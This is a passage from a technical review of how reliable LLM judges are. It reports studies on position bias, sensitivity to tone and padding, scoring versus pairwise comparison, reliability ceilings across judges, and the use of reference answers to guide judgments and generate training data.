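The statistical model BayesJudge uses these verdicts to estimate a position offset β for each judge: −0.11 for DeepSeek, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where negative values favour the second answer. The offset shifts the log-odds of choosing the first answer by 2β. On a pair of equally good summaries, leaving ties aside, DeepSeek would therefore pick the second one 55% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 76% and Claude Haiku 4.5 99%. A later model from the same family, Claude Haiku 5.5, did far better in the CALM rerun, but the prompts and data differ too much to attribute the whole improvement to the newer model.

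Mazur's benchmark from April 2026 uses lightly edited versions of one story. The median judge changed its winner in 45% of comparisons when the order changed, and GPT-5.4 did so in 66%. Randomness could account for the median, but 66% is above the 50% ceiling, so GPT-5.4 must have been reacting to position. (On fully identical answers, which deserve a tie, Soumik measured almost no position bias.)

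### Why close pairs flip more

These results can be consistent with each other under the simple model from the previous section. At temperature 0, a judge's verdict flips whenever its preference d for one answer is weaker than its position bonus b. The flip rate is therefore the share of pairs with |d| < |b|, which depends on the pairs as much as on the judge.

Suppose b = 0.5 and the preferences follow a bell curve around zero. If the answers differ widely in quality and d has a standard deviation of 3, the judge flips on 13% of pairs. If the answers are similar in quality and the standard deviation is 0.8, the same judge flips on 47%.

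Feng and colleagues tested this directly in December 2025 with SAGE, a set of 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability, while in the hard version they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges and questions are the same in both, so the only difference is how close the answers are in quality.

| Judge | Inconsistent on easy pairs (%) | Inconsistent on hard pairs (%) |
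|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 | 57.3 |

These rates include more than position bias, because the judges ran at their default temperature and a win in one order with a tie in the other counts as inconsistent. But both columns use the same settings and scoring, so the large increase comes from the answers. The increase also does not depend on Gemini's writing style. When Feng and colleagues had a Qwen model write the hard answers instead, the rate for one judge moved only from 38.8% to 38.6%.

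Twenty graduate-level annotators also found hard pairs more difficult, judging 33.2% of them inconsistently, compared with 14.5% of easy pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent less often on both, but the comparison is unfair to the humans because different people judged the two orders. The human rates therefore also include ordinary disagreement between people.

*Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 judges and more than 150,000 judgments on MT-Bench and DevBench, a software development benchmark. (Soumik's paper has the same main title.) Most of the judges were consistent when they saw the same prompt again. GPT-4o, for instance, repeated almost every verdict on MT-Bench, but it changed 24% of them when the order of the answers changed, close to its 21-point excess in the CALM rerun.

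Shi and colleagues found that the quality gap between two answers strongly affects position bias, while the length of the prompt has little effect. The first result comes partly from how they measure the gap. They calculate it from the judge's own win rates and count inconsistent verdicts as ties, which pull the win rate towards one half. A judge that contradicted itself on every pair would get a gap of zero, whatever the real difference in quality. SAGE avoids this problem because it defines hard pairs by the source of the answers.

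The direction of the bias also changed with the task. GPT-4 leaned slightly towards the second answer on MT-Bench and towards the first on DevBench. An offset estimated on one kind of question may therefore be wrong for another.

How close two answers seem to people only partly explains position bias. In every LLMBar pair, one answer is clearly better, but the worse one often looks more attractive, which can leave a judge undecided. Zhang and colleagues gave three judges the same summaries, but the number of inconsistent pairs ranged from 142 to 908 across the judges. The CALM rerun shows that some 2026 judges have little position bias on ordinary preference data, but not how they would handle near-identical answers.

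### Whether flips on close pairs matter

Flips may do little harm if they mostly affect pairs that are nearly tied. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) argue that this holds when the goal is to rank texts or systems. Their argument starts from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap Δ between two texts' scores is the log-odds of the stronger one winning. A flipped verdict is unsurprising at Δ = 0.2, where the stronger text wins 55% of the time, but at Δ = 3, where it wins 95% of the time, a flip is strong evidence that the judge has made an error.

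This shows how surprising a flip is, but not how much it changes the ranking. When every text meets every other equally often, the Bradley–Terry ranking depends only on the number of wins, and one flipped verdict moves one win whether the pair is close or far apart. Over many flips, however, the stronger text loses more wins on average when the pair is far apart. At Δ = 3, a flip takes a win from the stronger text 95% of the time and gives it one 5% of the time, a net loss of about 0.9 wins per flip. At Δ = 0.2, the net loss is about 0.1 because most flips cancel out.

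In a simulation by Brocai and Becker, every judge agreed with humans on exactly 60% of pairs, and the judges differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The rankings became less accurate as more of the errors fell on far pairs. Judges with the same overall agreement with humans can therefore differ greatly in how well they rank.

They then tested six small models on 200 school reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding and 200 student essays with human grades. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 66% of the quarter of passage pairs closest in ease of understanding, and on 96% of the quarter farthest apart. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were only 9% and 46%. Over all passage pairs, it gave contradictory verdicts on 78%, always favouring the first text. Its ranking still had a correlation of 0.676 with the human one, nearly as high as the 0.691 for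 GPT-5.4-nano, which gave contradictory verdicts on only 22% of pairs.

Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, the correlation between consistency and ranking accuracy was 0.897 for far pairs, 0.245 for close pairs and 0.559 for all pairs together. Only the correlation for far pairs was statistically significant.

The data support checking judges on far pairs, but twelve points are too few to show that consistency on close pairs is irrelevant. A rough 95% interval around the close-pair correlation of 0.245 runs from about −0.4 to 0.7. Calculated for each collection from the published figures, that correlation is 0.03 for the reading passages and 0.83 for the essays. The far-pair correlation is more stable, at 0.81 and 0.99.

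For position errors to cancel out, the order must also be balanced. If one system always comes first, every flip caused by position helps the same system, and the errors add up. Errors from a preference for length also add up, because the preference favours the same texts in every comparison.

Brocai and Becker concede that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and as leaderboards compare models of nearly equal strength. A made-up example shows the cost. Suppose a judge that never contradicts itself would prefer model X on 60% of questions. Another judge contradicts itself on 45% of them and prefers X on 60% of the rest. With conflicts counted as half a win, X's win rate is

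0.55 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.555

X still leads, but its win rate is now 5.5 points above 50% instead of 10. The comparison now needs about 180 questions, up from 96, to put that win rate two standard errors above 50%.

Individual verdicts, such as those that select training data or pick a draft for a user, are not averaged, so each flip can change the outcome. These comparisons are often between answers from the same model, as in the hard version of SAGE, where even Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on a quarter of pairs.

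### Other biases in the CALM rerun

Newer judges have not improved on every bias. The table gives the excess for other changes Lukassen and colleagues made to the answers or the prompt.

| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five 2026 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding added to the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Padding added to the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Emotional tone, on either answer | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |
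| Invented citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Famous model named as author of the worse answer | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 |

Verbosity bias has reversed since GPT-3.5 Turbo, which favored padded answers. Padding the worse answer lowered its accuracy from 86% to 72%, and padding the better one raised it to 95%. The 2026 judges penalize padding, so padding the better answer lowered their median accuracy from 97% to 85%, while padding the worse one barely changed it. CALM originally padded only the worse answer, and on that test alone the newer judges would appear to have almost no verbosity bias.

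Some of this reaction may be reasonable, because both answers in each pair were correct and differed mainly in clarity, and padding can make a clear answer less clear. The same problem affects the tone test, in which GPT-4-Turbo rewrote answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. When the better answer had one of these tones, the median accuracy of the 2026 judges fell from 97% to 30%. The size of the bias is uncertain because the rewriting may have changed more than the tone, and Lukassen and colleagues added no human checks beyond those reported for CALM.

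The effect of invented citations also reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured answers that contained one, whereas the newer judges avoid them. Their median accuracy rose from 67% to 89% when the worse answer had the citation and fell to 31% when the better answer had it. It may be right to penalise some of these citations, such as one that attributes a remark about a bird leaving its nest to Nelson Mandela. A test with real sources would show whether the judges penalise citations in general.

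### Judges that return only probabilities

Position bias is still common in typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text. Most are language models fine-tuned for this purpose. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of them on the same 439 pairs. The excess ranged from 8 points for Jev and Perplexity Decider to 24 for Tev1. All eight met the study's criterion for a bias, whereas none of the 2026 LLM judges did.

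This does not prove that the fine-tuning creates the bias. Clef, one of the eight, is built on Qwen3.8-27B. Its excess is 14 points against Qwen's 6, but swapping the answers changed nearly the same share of verdicts for both models, 13.9% for Clef and 14.8% for Qwen. Clef repeats every verdict when it sees the same prompt again, so all its changes count towards the excess. Qwen also changes verdicts by chance when a prompt is repeated, and subtracting those chance changes removes more than half of its total.

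Flips concentrate on close calls. Lukassen and colleagues cite an earlier test of Jev in which swapping the answers changed 46% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6, but only 3 of 1,293 with a probability of 0.9 or more. In their own test, averaging the probabilities from both orders changed the accuracy of the eight models by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points, and only Tev1's gain was clearly more than noise. However, judging a pair in both orders with a typed decision model costs, at the median, about 5% as much as a single verdict from a 2026 LLM judge.

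## Scoring one answer or comparing two

A judge that scores each answer in a separate call avoids position bias without any order swapping, because it sees only one answer at a time. But two studies seem to disagree on which format is better overall. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found that a confident or flattering tone sways judges far less when they score answers than when they compare them. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found that judges agree with one another much more when they compare answers.

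### What each format asks and costs

A pointwise judge needs an absolute standard. To give an answer 7 out of 10, it has to decide what a 7 is, then apply the same standard in the next call, when the first answer is no longer in its context. A pairwise judge only has to decide which of two answers is better, but its verdict does not show whether either is good.

The number of judge calls for N answers to one question depends on the design:

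| Design | Judge calls | Calls for 10 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Score each answer | N | 10 |
| Compare each answer with a fixed baseline, both orders | 2N | 20 |
| Compare all pairs, one order | N(N − 1) / 2 | 45 |
| Compare all pairs, both orders | N(N − 1) | 90 |

Comparison prompts are also longer because each contains two answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini judged sets of four answers, and comparing every pair once used 2.4 times as many tokens as scoring each answer.

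Leaderboards can use fewer judge calls by matching a new model mainly against opponents of similar strength. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a tournament, in which a newcomer to a leaderboard of 20 models faces 5 opponents instead of 19. The resulting ranking is nearly as accurate as one from all possible pairings.

Verbosity bias, style bias and self-preference can affect both scoring and comparison. Position bias and circular preferences (X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X) can only occur in comparisons. When scoring, judges differ in strictness and often give many answers the same number, and the order of the options on the scale can affect the result.

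### The comparative trap

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, were among the first to show that whether it is better to score answers one at a time (pointwise) or compare two (pairwise) depends on the data. They tested both formats on MT-Bench and on the 319 adversarial pairs of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks attractive. For pointwise judging, the answer with the higher score wins. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that match the human label.

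| Judge | LLMBar, scoring | LLMBar, comparing | MT-Bench, scoring | MT-Bench, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

Scoring one answer at a time was more accurate than comparing two on LLMBar for all four judges, while comparing was more accurate on MT-Bench. Jeong and colleagues suggest that seeing two answers together draws attention to superficial differences, such as which one reads better. They also examined the judges' explanations for 100 wrong pairwise verdicts on LLMBar and found that in 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but still chose it.

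Ties probably explain much of the large gap on MT-Bench. Jeong and colleagues used whole-number scores there, which often tie, but fractional scores on LLMBar. Wang, Zhang and Choi used fractional scores on MT-Bench too, on pairs where all human voters agreed. GPT-4o was right on 83.6% of those pairs when scoring and 87.3% when comparing, a gap of less than 4 points instead of 17.

Jeong and colleagues' remedy, PrePair, combines the two formats. The judge first writes a critique of each answer in a separate call, then compares the answers with both critiques in the prompt. On LLMBar, PrePair raised GPT-4o-mini from 68.0% to 78.1%, matching its result from scoring one answer at a time, but raised GPT-4o only from 85.9% to 86.2%. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o-mini dropped 3 points and GPT-4o stayed the same.

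### How tone sways a comparison

LLMBar's answers differ in both content and style. Tripathi and colleagues isolated style by rewriting answers without changing their content. They used three "distractors" (features that should not affect the verdict): an assertive tone, complex and wordy language, and flattery.

The first experiment used 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting rules that a program can check, such as "reply in exactly 3 paragraphs". GPT-4 wrote an answer that followed all three rules, then rewrote it with a distractor without breaking any of them. Judges were told to consider only the formatting rules, so the correct verdict was always a tie. Judges that scored the two versions separately gave them the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. Judges that compared them called a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, and tended to prefer the rewritten version.

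The second experiment used MT-Bench and had three steps:

1. The judge evaluated a pair of answers, and the researchers recorded the loser.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote the losing answer with one distractor. Its instructions were to keep all facts and figures, including any errors.
3. The judge evaluated the pair again, with the winner unchanged.

In one example, an answer to a puzzle about bus passengers gives 15 instead of the correct 38. The assertive version calls it "indisputable" that 15 people boarded. If the judge now picks the answer it rejected before, the rewriting caused the change.

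| Judge | Changed when comparing (%) | Changed when scoring (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8 | 8.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 38.0 | 10.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 32.3 | 8.9 |

On average, judges' preferences changed in about 35% of cases when they compared two answers and 9% when they scored one at a time. The three distractors had nearly equal effects, and larger judges were no more resistant to them than small ones. Position bias does not explain the difference between comparing and scoring, because Tripathi and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and combined the results.

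Coarse scores may explain part of the difference. Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 7, rounding to a whole number, and an assertive tone adds 0.3 points before rounding. If two answers are otherwise equal, the assertive one gets a higher score in about 30% of cases and the same score in the rest. In a direct comparison, the same judge could pick the assertive answer every time. Scoring would then reduce how often the bias affects the result, but the judge would still be biased.

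Coarseness alone would also hide real differences in quality, but it did not in a third test. Tripathi and colleagues paired a correct answer with one that broke one, two or three formatting rules, and made the faulty answer assertive. The judges' accuracy fell sharply when they compared the two answers, especially if the faulty one broke only one or two rules, but hardly changed when they scored each answer separately. This is stronger evidence than the MT-Bench result, because MT-Bench has no objective winner and people might also prefer a more confident or polite answer.

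The effect can also change rankings. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on MT-Bench more assertive, those models climbed considerably in the pairwise ranking, while the ranking based on scores changed less.

All four judges are open models from 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. Lukassen and colleagues' 2026 tests suggest that newer judges still react strongly to emotional tone when they compare answers, but now tend to penalise it. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) found a similar difference between scoring and comparing in judges of recorded speech. Adding a second of silence to both ends of a clip barely changed the scores of one judge, UniSRM, but when it compared clips, it chose the padded one only 7% of the time.

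### What scores miss

Comparing two answers makes a judge easier to distract, but the same sensitivity lets it detect real differences. Landesberg tested this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers that already had reference quality scores. The prompt asked for a score from 0 to 100, but in the main dataset GPT-5 used only about 20 different values. It gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of pairs. When it compared the answers directly, it called a tie in 3.9%.

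When GPT-5 compared two answers that had tied on score but had a winner in the reference, it picked the correct one 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% for small differences in quality to 94.1% for large ones. With half credit for ties, overall accuracy rose from 60.5% with scores to 80.6% with comparisons.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found a similar pattern but interpreted it differently. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judged pairs of answers to 29 tasks, 50 times in each format. The models' average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, yet in comparisons they often picked a winner. Yagubyan concludes that comparisons can exaggerate differences that barely exist. But both answers averaged more than 9 out of 10, which left little room on the scale to separate them. The study also has no outside labels to show whether the winners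 were better. Landesberg's study has such labels, and its comparisons contained information that the scores had lost.

Scoring answers can miss small effects that comparing them reveals. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) altered a model's internal activity so that its answers emphasised particular values. Judges that compared answers picked the altered ones 55% to 65% of the time. When judges scored answers from 0 to 10, the strength of the alteration explained less than 3% of the variation in scores.

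Comparing two answers is not always better than scoring one, though. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference between the formats overall. Many models gave every reply the same score, which made their scores useless for ranking. Qwen 2.5 72B did vary its scores, and it agreed with humans on coherence more when scoring (kappa 0.353) than when comparing (0.245).

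Landesberg also found that a method that does better on pairs may not do better at choosing the best of several answers. Recovery is the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the judge achieves. With four answers per question, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2% by scoring each answer and 12.3% by comparing all six pairs. GPT-5 recovered 79.8% and 68.6%. The samples were small, at 100 and 40 questions. The judge also compared each pair only once, in a single order, so position bias may have contributed to the difference.

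### Why more questions cannot fix a single judge

Anand asks how well the result of one judge would match that of another, and how much of the difference remains however many questions the benchmark has. The study splits about 350,000 judgments into separate sources of variation. Here a system is a model with a particular prompt configuration, and an item is one question. A score is the sum of

overall average + system effect + item effect + judge effect + interactions + random error

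When two systems answer the same items and are scored by the same judges, a hard item or a strict judge lowers both systems' scores without changing the gap between them. Interactions do change the gap. In a system-by-item interaction, a system does unusually well on certain items. In a system-by-judge interaction, a judge rates a system higher or lower than other judges do, beyond what the judge's general strictness explains.

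Reliability is the share of variance in the systems' average scores that comes from the systems themselves:

reliability = V_s / (V_s + V_error)

V_error = V_si / n_i + V_sj / n_j + V_sij / (n_i n_j) + V_e / (n_i n_j n_r)

V_s is the variance between systems. V_si, V_sj and V_sij are the variances of the interactions with items, judges and both, and V_e is the random error. The numbers of items, judges and repeated runs are n_i, n_j and n_r. As the number of items grows, every term in V_error shrinks towards zero except V_sj / n_j. With a single judge, reliability therefore cannot exceed

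ceiling = V_s / (V_s + V_sj)

A judge that favours one system does so equally on every question, so adding judges helps reduce the bias, while adding questions does not.

Anand estimated this ceiling for pointwise judging with a general rubric from 0 to 5, repeating each judgment three times. The data covered 42 systems on three public benchmarks, plus a fourth set of questions chosen because they separate systems well. The nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an older one and a duplicate of another judge from a different provider. The last column excludes these three.

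| Questions from | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Questions chosen to separate systems | 0.746 | 0.929 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |

A common threshold for acceptable reliability is 0.8. No set reaches it when all nine judges are included, but all except MT-Bench reach it when only the six current judges are included.

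For pairwise judging, four judges compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 questions in both orders. After Anand removed incomplete data, 11 systems and 19 questions remained. The variance between systems was 0.0801 and the system-by-judge variance was 0.0011, so

ceiling = 0.0801 / (0.0801 + 0.0011) = 0.986

The judges almost completely agreed on which systems did better against the baseline. People also seem to agree more easily on comparisons than on scores. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had five experts judge paintings both ways, and their rankings agreed more when they compared paintings than when they scored them, in at least 14 of 15 combinations of painting type and quality.

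The pairwise result of 0.986 is uncertain because it rests on only 11 systems, and its 95% interval runs from 0.934 to 1.000. The systems also ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4-mini, and such large differences increase V_s. Without the models from 2023, V_s roughly halved and the ceiling was 0.954 to 0.974, depending on the order, with one interval reaching down to 0.824. Anand notes that even this lower bound is above the pointwise ceilings of 0.600 to 0.798, but it is below the 0.829 to 0.929 that three of the four sets reached with current judges. Comparing two answers probably gives more agreement than scoring one with a general rubric, but the advantage may be modest if the judges are current and the questions are well chosen.

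A high ceiling also doesn't mean that one judge can detect small improvements. Even with unlimited questions, the smallest difference in win rate that a single judge can reliably detect is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.0011) = 0.092

or 9.2 percentage points. Anand collected 53 improvements in win rate from published papers, and their median was 7.0 points. One judge is enough to rank systems as different as those in the test, but not to confirm a typical published gain.

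### The price of comparing

In Anand's pairwise test, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. This gap is larger than the median published gain of 7.0 points. A system that always comes first would win about 4.3 points more often than with balanced orders.

If every system's answer is shown first against the same baseline, the average advantage of being shown first largely cancels when the systems are compared with each other. However, the advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25. Some of this variation must be chance, since each figure is based on about 20 questions, but any real variation would distort the ranking.

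Judging each pair of answers in both orders removes most of the order bias, but few researchers report doing so. In Anand's audit, only 15.9% of the papers that compare systems with an LLM judge controlled the order. The share may be higher among papers whose judges compare two answers directly, because the audit also includes papers that score answers one at a time and so have no order to control.

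Circular preferences are a smaller problem. A judge that chose winners by coin flip would have circular preferences on a quarter of all sets of three answers, because two of the eight possible outcomes are circular. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found a rate close to that for GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 21% to 23% of instructions. For GPT-4-Turbo, the rate was 4.0% when the three models being compared differed clearly in ability and 8.5% when they were similar. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of long answers, reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

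Position bias causes some but not all of these cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a judge may switch between several standards, each consistent on its own. Suppose it ranks the answers X, Y, Z by accuracy; Y, Z, X by clarity; and Z, X, Y by completeness, and uses each standard a third of the time. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each with a probability of two thirds.

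Xu, Ruis and colleagues found no cycles among models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions. Smaller inconsistencies remained, and only 4 of the 20 models kept the same rank regardless of which model served as the baseline.

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had LLM judges compare eight summaries of each document, which gives 56 sets of three. On coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of these sets were circular (A beats B, B beats C, but C beats A), but a third to half of the documents had at least one. Gupta and Kumar also tried removing all the cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible, but this did not consistently bring the rankings closer to human ones.

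### Judges can agree because they share a bias

Tripathi and colleagues test whether a judge resists irrelevant features, while Anand tests whether different judges agree, so their results do not contradict each other. Judges can agree because they share a bias. All four judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested, from two model families, changed their preference on 32% to 38% of pairs.

A shared bias can even raise Anand's ceiling. Suppose differences in real quality produce a variance of 0.04 between systems, and the system-by-judge variance is 0.02. The ceiling is then 0.04 / 0.06, or 0.67. Suppose every judge also likes an assertive tone, and differences in tone that are independent of quality add another 0.04 to the variance between systems. The judges now agree more and the ceiling rises to 0.08 / 0.10, or 0.80, although half of the variance between systems comes from tone.

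In Anand's pointwise data, answer length explains 13% to 17% of the variance between systems on the public benchmarks. Some longer answers may deserve their higher scores, but any preference for length that the judges share would count as a real difference between systems.

Anand also checked scores against human experts on SummEval, the collection of rated summaries. Going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, but the correlation with the experts' ranking rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

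Neither study measures both properties. Repeating Anand's pairwise test with distractors added to some systems' answers would show how much of the agreement remains. Until that is tested, scoring is safer when a judge checks a definite requirement or when developers can tune a model's style to match the judge's preferences. Comparing in both orders is better for detecting small differences between answers of similar style.

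### Getting more out of scores

Some of the weaknesses of scoring come from how researchers ask for scores and read them. One fix is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If a judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to a score of 7 and 0.4 to a score of 8, the usual method records 7, while the weighted average is 7.4. An answer with the probabilities reversed would get 7.6 instead of 8.

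Wang, Zhang and Choi compared two ways of scoring answers from 1 to 9 on RewardBench, without asking the judge for reasoning. One used the judge's most likely score, and the other used the average of all possible scores, weighted by probability. With the most likely score, GPT-4o gave both answers the same score in 17% of pairs. The average was higher for the right answer in 72% of those pairs. Using the average instead of the most likely score raised accuracy over all pairs from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o, and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

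GPT-4o still did better when comparing answers, at up to 90.5%, but Llama did better when scoring them than when choosing between them. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that only a strong judge can make good use of seeing both answers. Asking Llama to score both answers in one prompt came closer, at 76.8%.

A better scoring prompt can also help. Anand reran the MT-Bench questions with the benchmark's own prompt template, its scale from 1 to 10, and reference answers from GPT-4 for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On the same 38 systems, 33 questions and eight judges, the ceiling rose from 0.623 with the general rubric to 0.798. (MT-Bench also reached 0.798 with the general rubric and six current judges, but this is a coincidence.) The share of variance due to real differences between systems rose from 4.8% to 8.4%, and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 questions fell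 from 18 to 3. The template, scale and references all changed at once, so the test cannot isolate the effect of the reference answers.

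## Giving the judge a reference answer

Including a reference answer in the prompt lets the judge compare an answer with the reference instead of deciding from its own knowledge whether the answer is correct.

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a word problem to show how a reference answer changes the judge's task. Leo has 20 apples, gives half of them to his sister, buys 12 more and uses 5 for a pie. Asked how many he has left, a model answers 11. A judge without a reference must work out that the correct number is 17 while reading a step-by-step solution that ends in 11, whereas a judge with a reference only has to notice that the two numbers differ. This is easier, but the verdict now depends on the reference being right and on the judge using it sensibly.

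### Solving the problem before reading the answers

The best-known version of this method comes from Zheng and colleagues (2023). They noticed that GPT-4 sometimes accepted wrong answers to simple math problems that it could solve when asked separately. The wrong answers in the prompt had misled it. They therefore had GPT-4 solve each problem without seeing the answers, then put its solution into the judging prompt as the reference.

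They tried this on 10 mathematics questions that two small models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, had answered, and showed each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 judgments with the usual prompt, in 6 when it reasoned step by step before its verdict, and in 3 when it had the reference. The fall from 14 to 3 is probably too large to be chance, but ten questions are too few to show that a reference works better than step-by-step reasoning. The numbers are also out of date, because current models are far better at mathematics than GPT-4 was. MT-Bench's template still uses the procedure.

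### References from a stronger model

In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether references also help with instructions whose answers no program can check. Eleven open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, compared pairs of answers in both orders. The reference was GPT-4o's answer to the same instruction.

The 1,385 human-labeled pairs come from LLMBar, MT-Bench, InstruSum and HREF. InstruSum contains summaries that had to follow a specific instruction, for instance about length or focus. HREF covers tasks such as classification, extraction and rewriting.

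Shi and colleagues wrote two prompts. The first, RefEval, still asks which answer follows the instruction better, but explains how to use the reference. In condensed form, it looks like this:

> Decide which output follows the instruction better. The reference output is accurate and shows what success looks like. Check the facts in each output against it, especially the numbers. Work out how the reference meets the instruction, then judge how closely each output does the same. Mark down anything that goes beyond the reference. Ignore the order of the outputs. Reply only with "Output (a)" or "Output (b)".

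With the second prompt, RefMatch, the judge picks the answer that is more similar to the reference. The judge first has to identify which parts of the reference matter for the instruction. Shared words or formatting don't count as a match if the answer doesn't follow the instruction.

The table gives average accuracy over the eleven judges and five datasets, counting LLMBar's natural and adversarial pairs as separate datasets. It also includes two older pairs of prompts, from LLMBar and HREF, that add a reference with little guidance on how to use it.

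| Prompts | Without a reference (%) | With GPT-4o's reference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| HREF | 72.5 | 74.8 |
| Shi and colleagues, RefMatch | 73.7 | 77.7 |
| Shi and colleagues, RefEval | 73.7 | 79.1 |

Shi and colleagues report that RefEval improves on LLMBar's plain prompt by 6.8 percentage points. Their own prompt without a reference is a fairer baseline, because it is nearly identical to RefEval apart from the lines about the reference. RefEval beats that prompt by 5.4 points, or by about 4 points if we average the figures they give for each judge. The older prompts gained only about 2 points from the same references, so much of the benefit depends on telling the judge what the reference is for.

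Weaker judges gained the most. RefEval raised accuracy from 61.2% to 69.6% for Mistral 7B and from 71.8% to 79.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 85.6% to 85.9% for Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen 2.5 14B fell from 83.3% to 82.4%, although the paper states that every model improved. When GPT-4o judged with its own references, RefEval raised its accuracy only from 86.8% to 87.6%, and RefMatch lowered it to 84.6%.

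This pattern suggests that references help partly by supplying information the judge lacks. They must also help in other ways, because Qwen 2.5 7B, a weak judge, improved from 71.0% to 73.1% with references from Tulu 2 7B, an older model of the same size, and to 73.5% with GPT-4o's. Even a mediocre reference may help a judge spot an answer that responds to a different request, as in LLMBar's largest adversarial group. The source of the references mattered more for Llama 3.1 70B, a stronger judge, which went from 83.2% to 83.4% with Tulu's references and to 85.6% with GPT-4o's.

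References also help when judges score one answer at a time. On a scale from 1 to 5, adding a reference raised accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6% for the eleven open models and from 80.0% to 81.7% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. More references add little. When judges compared each pair five times, using a reference from a different model each time, taking the majority verdict raised the average from 81.4% to 82.3%.

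Judges also agreed with each other more often, in 81.4% of cases rather than 76.6%, although a shared reference can lead them all to the same mistake.

### Using the verdicts as training data

Shi and colleagues then used reference-guided verdicts to train two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The procedure had four steps:

1. DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, wrote reference answers to about 60,000 instructions, at a cost of about $40.
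2. The small model learned to imitate these answers.
3. It then wrote five new answers to each instruction and acted as its own judge, comparing all ten pairs with the reference in view.
4. The best and worst of the five became a training example, from which the model learned to prefer the better answer.

The table compares the models after step 2 with the fully trained ones. The scores come from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks that compare a model's answers with GPT-4's.

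| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the references only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Plus its own verdicts, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Plus its own verdicts with RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

Most of the improvement after step 2 came from the self-judging, and using the reference added another 2.3 to 5.6 points. The smallest of these gains, for Qwen on Arena-Hard, is within the margin of error. RefEval worked about as well as training with ArmoRM, a separate model built to score answers.

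Both benchmarks use an LLM judge, so the result does not show that people would prefer the new models. RefEval also has the judge mark down anything that goes beyond the reference. In training, this rewards a model for resembling DeepSeek-V3, which helps only if DeepSeek-V3's answers are what people want.

### References that experts write or correct

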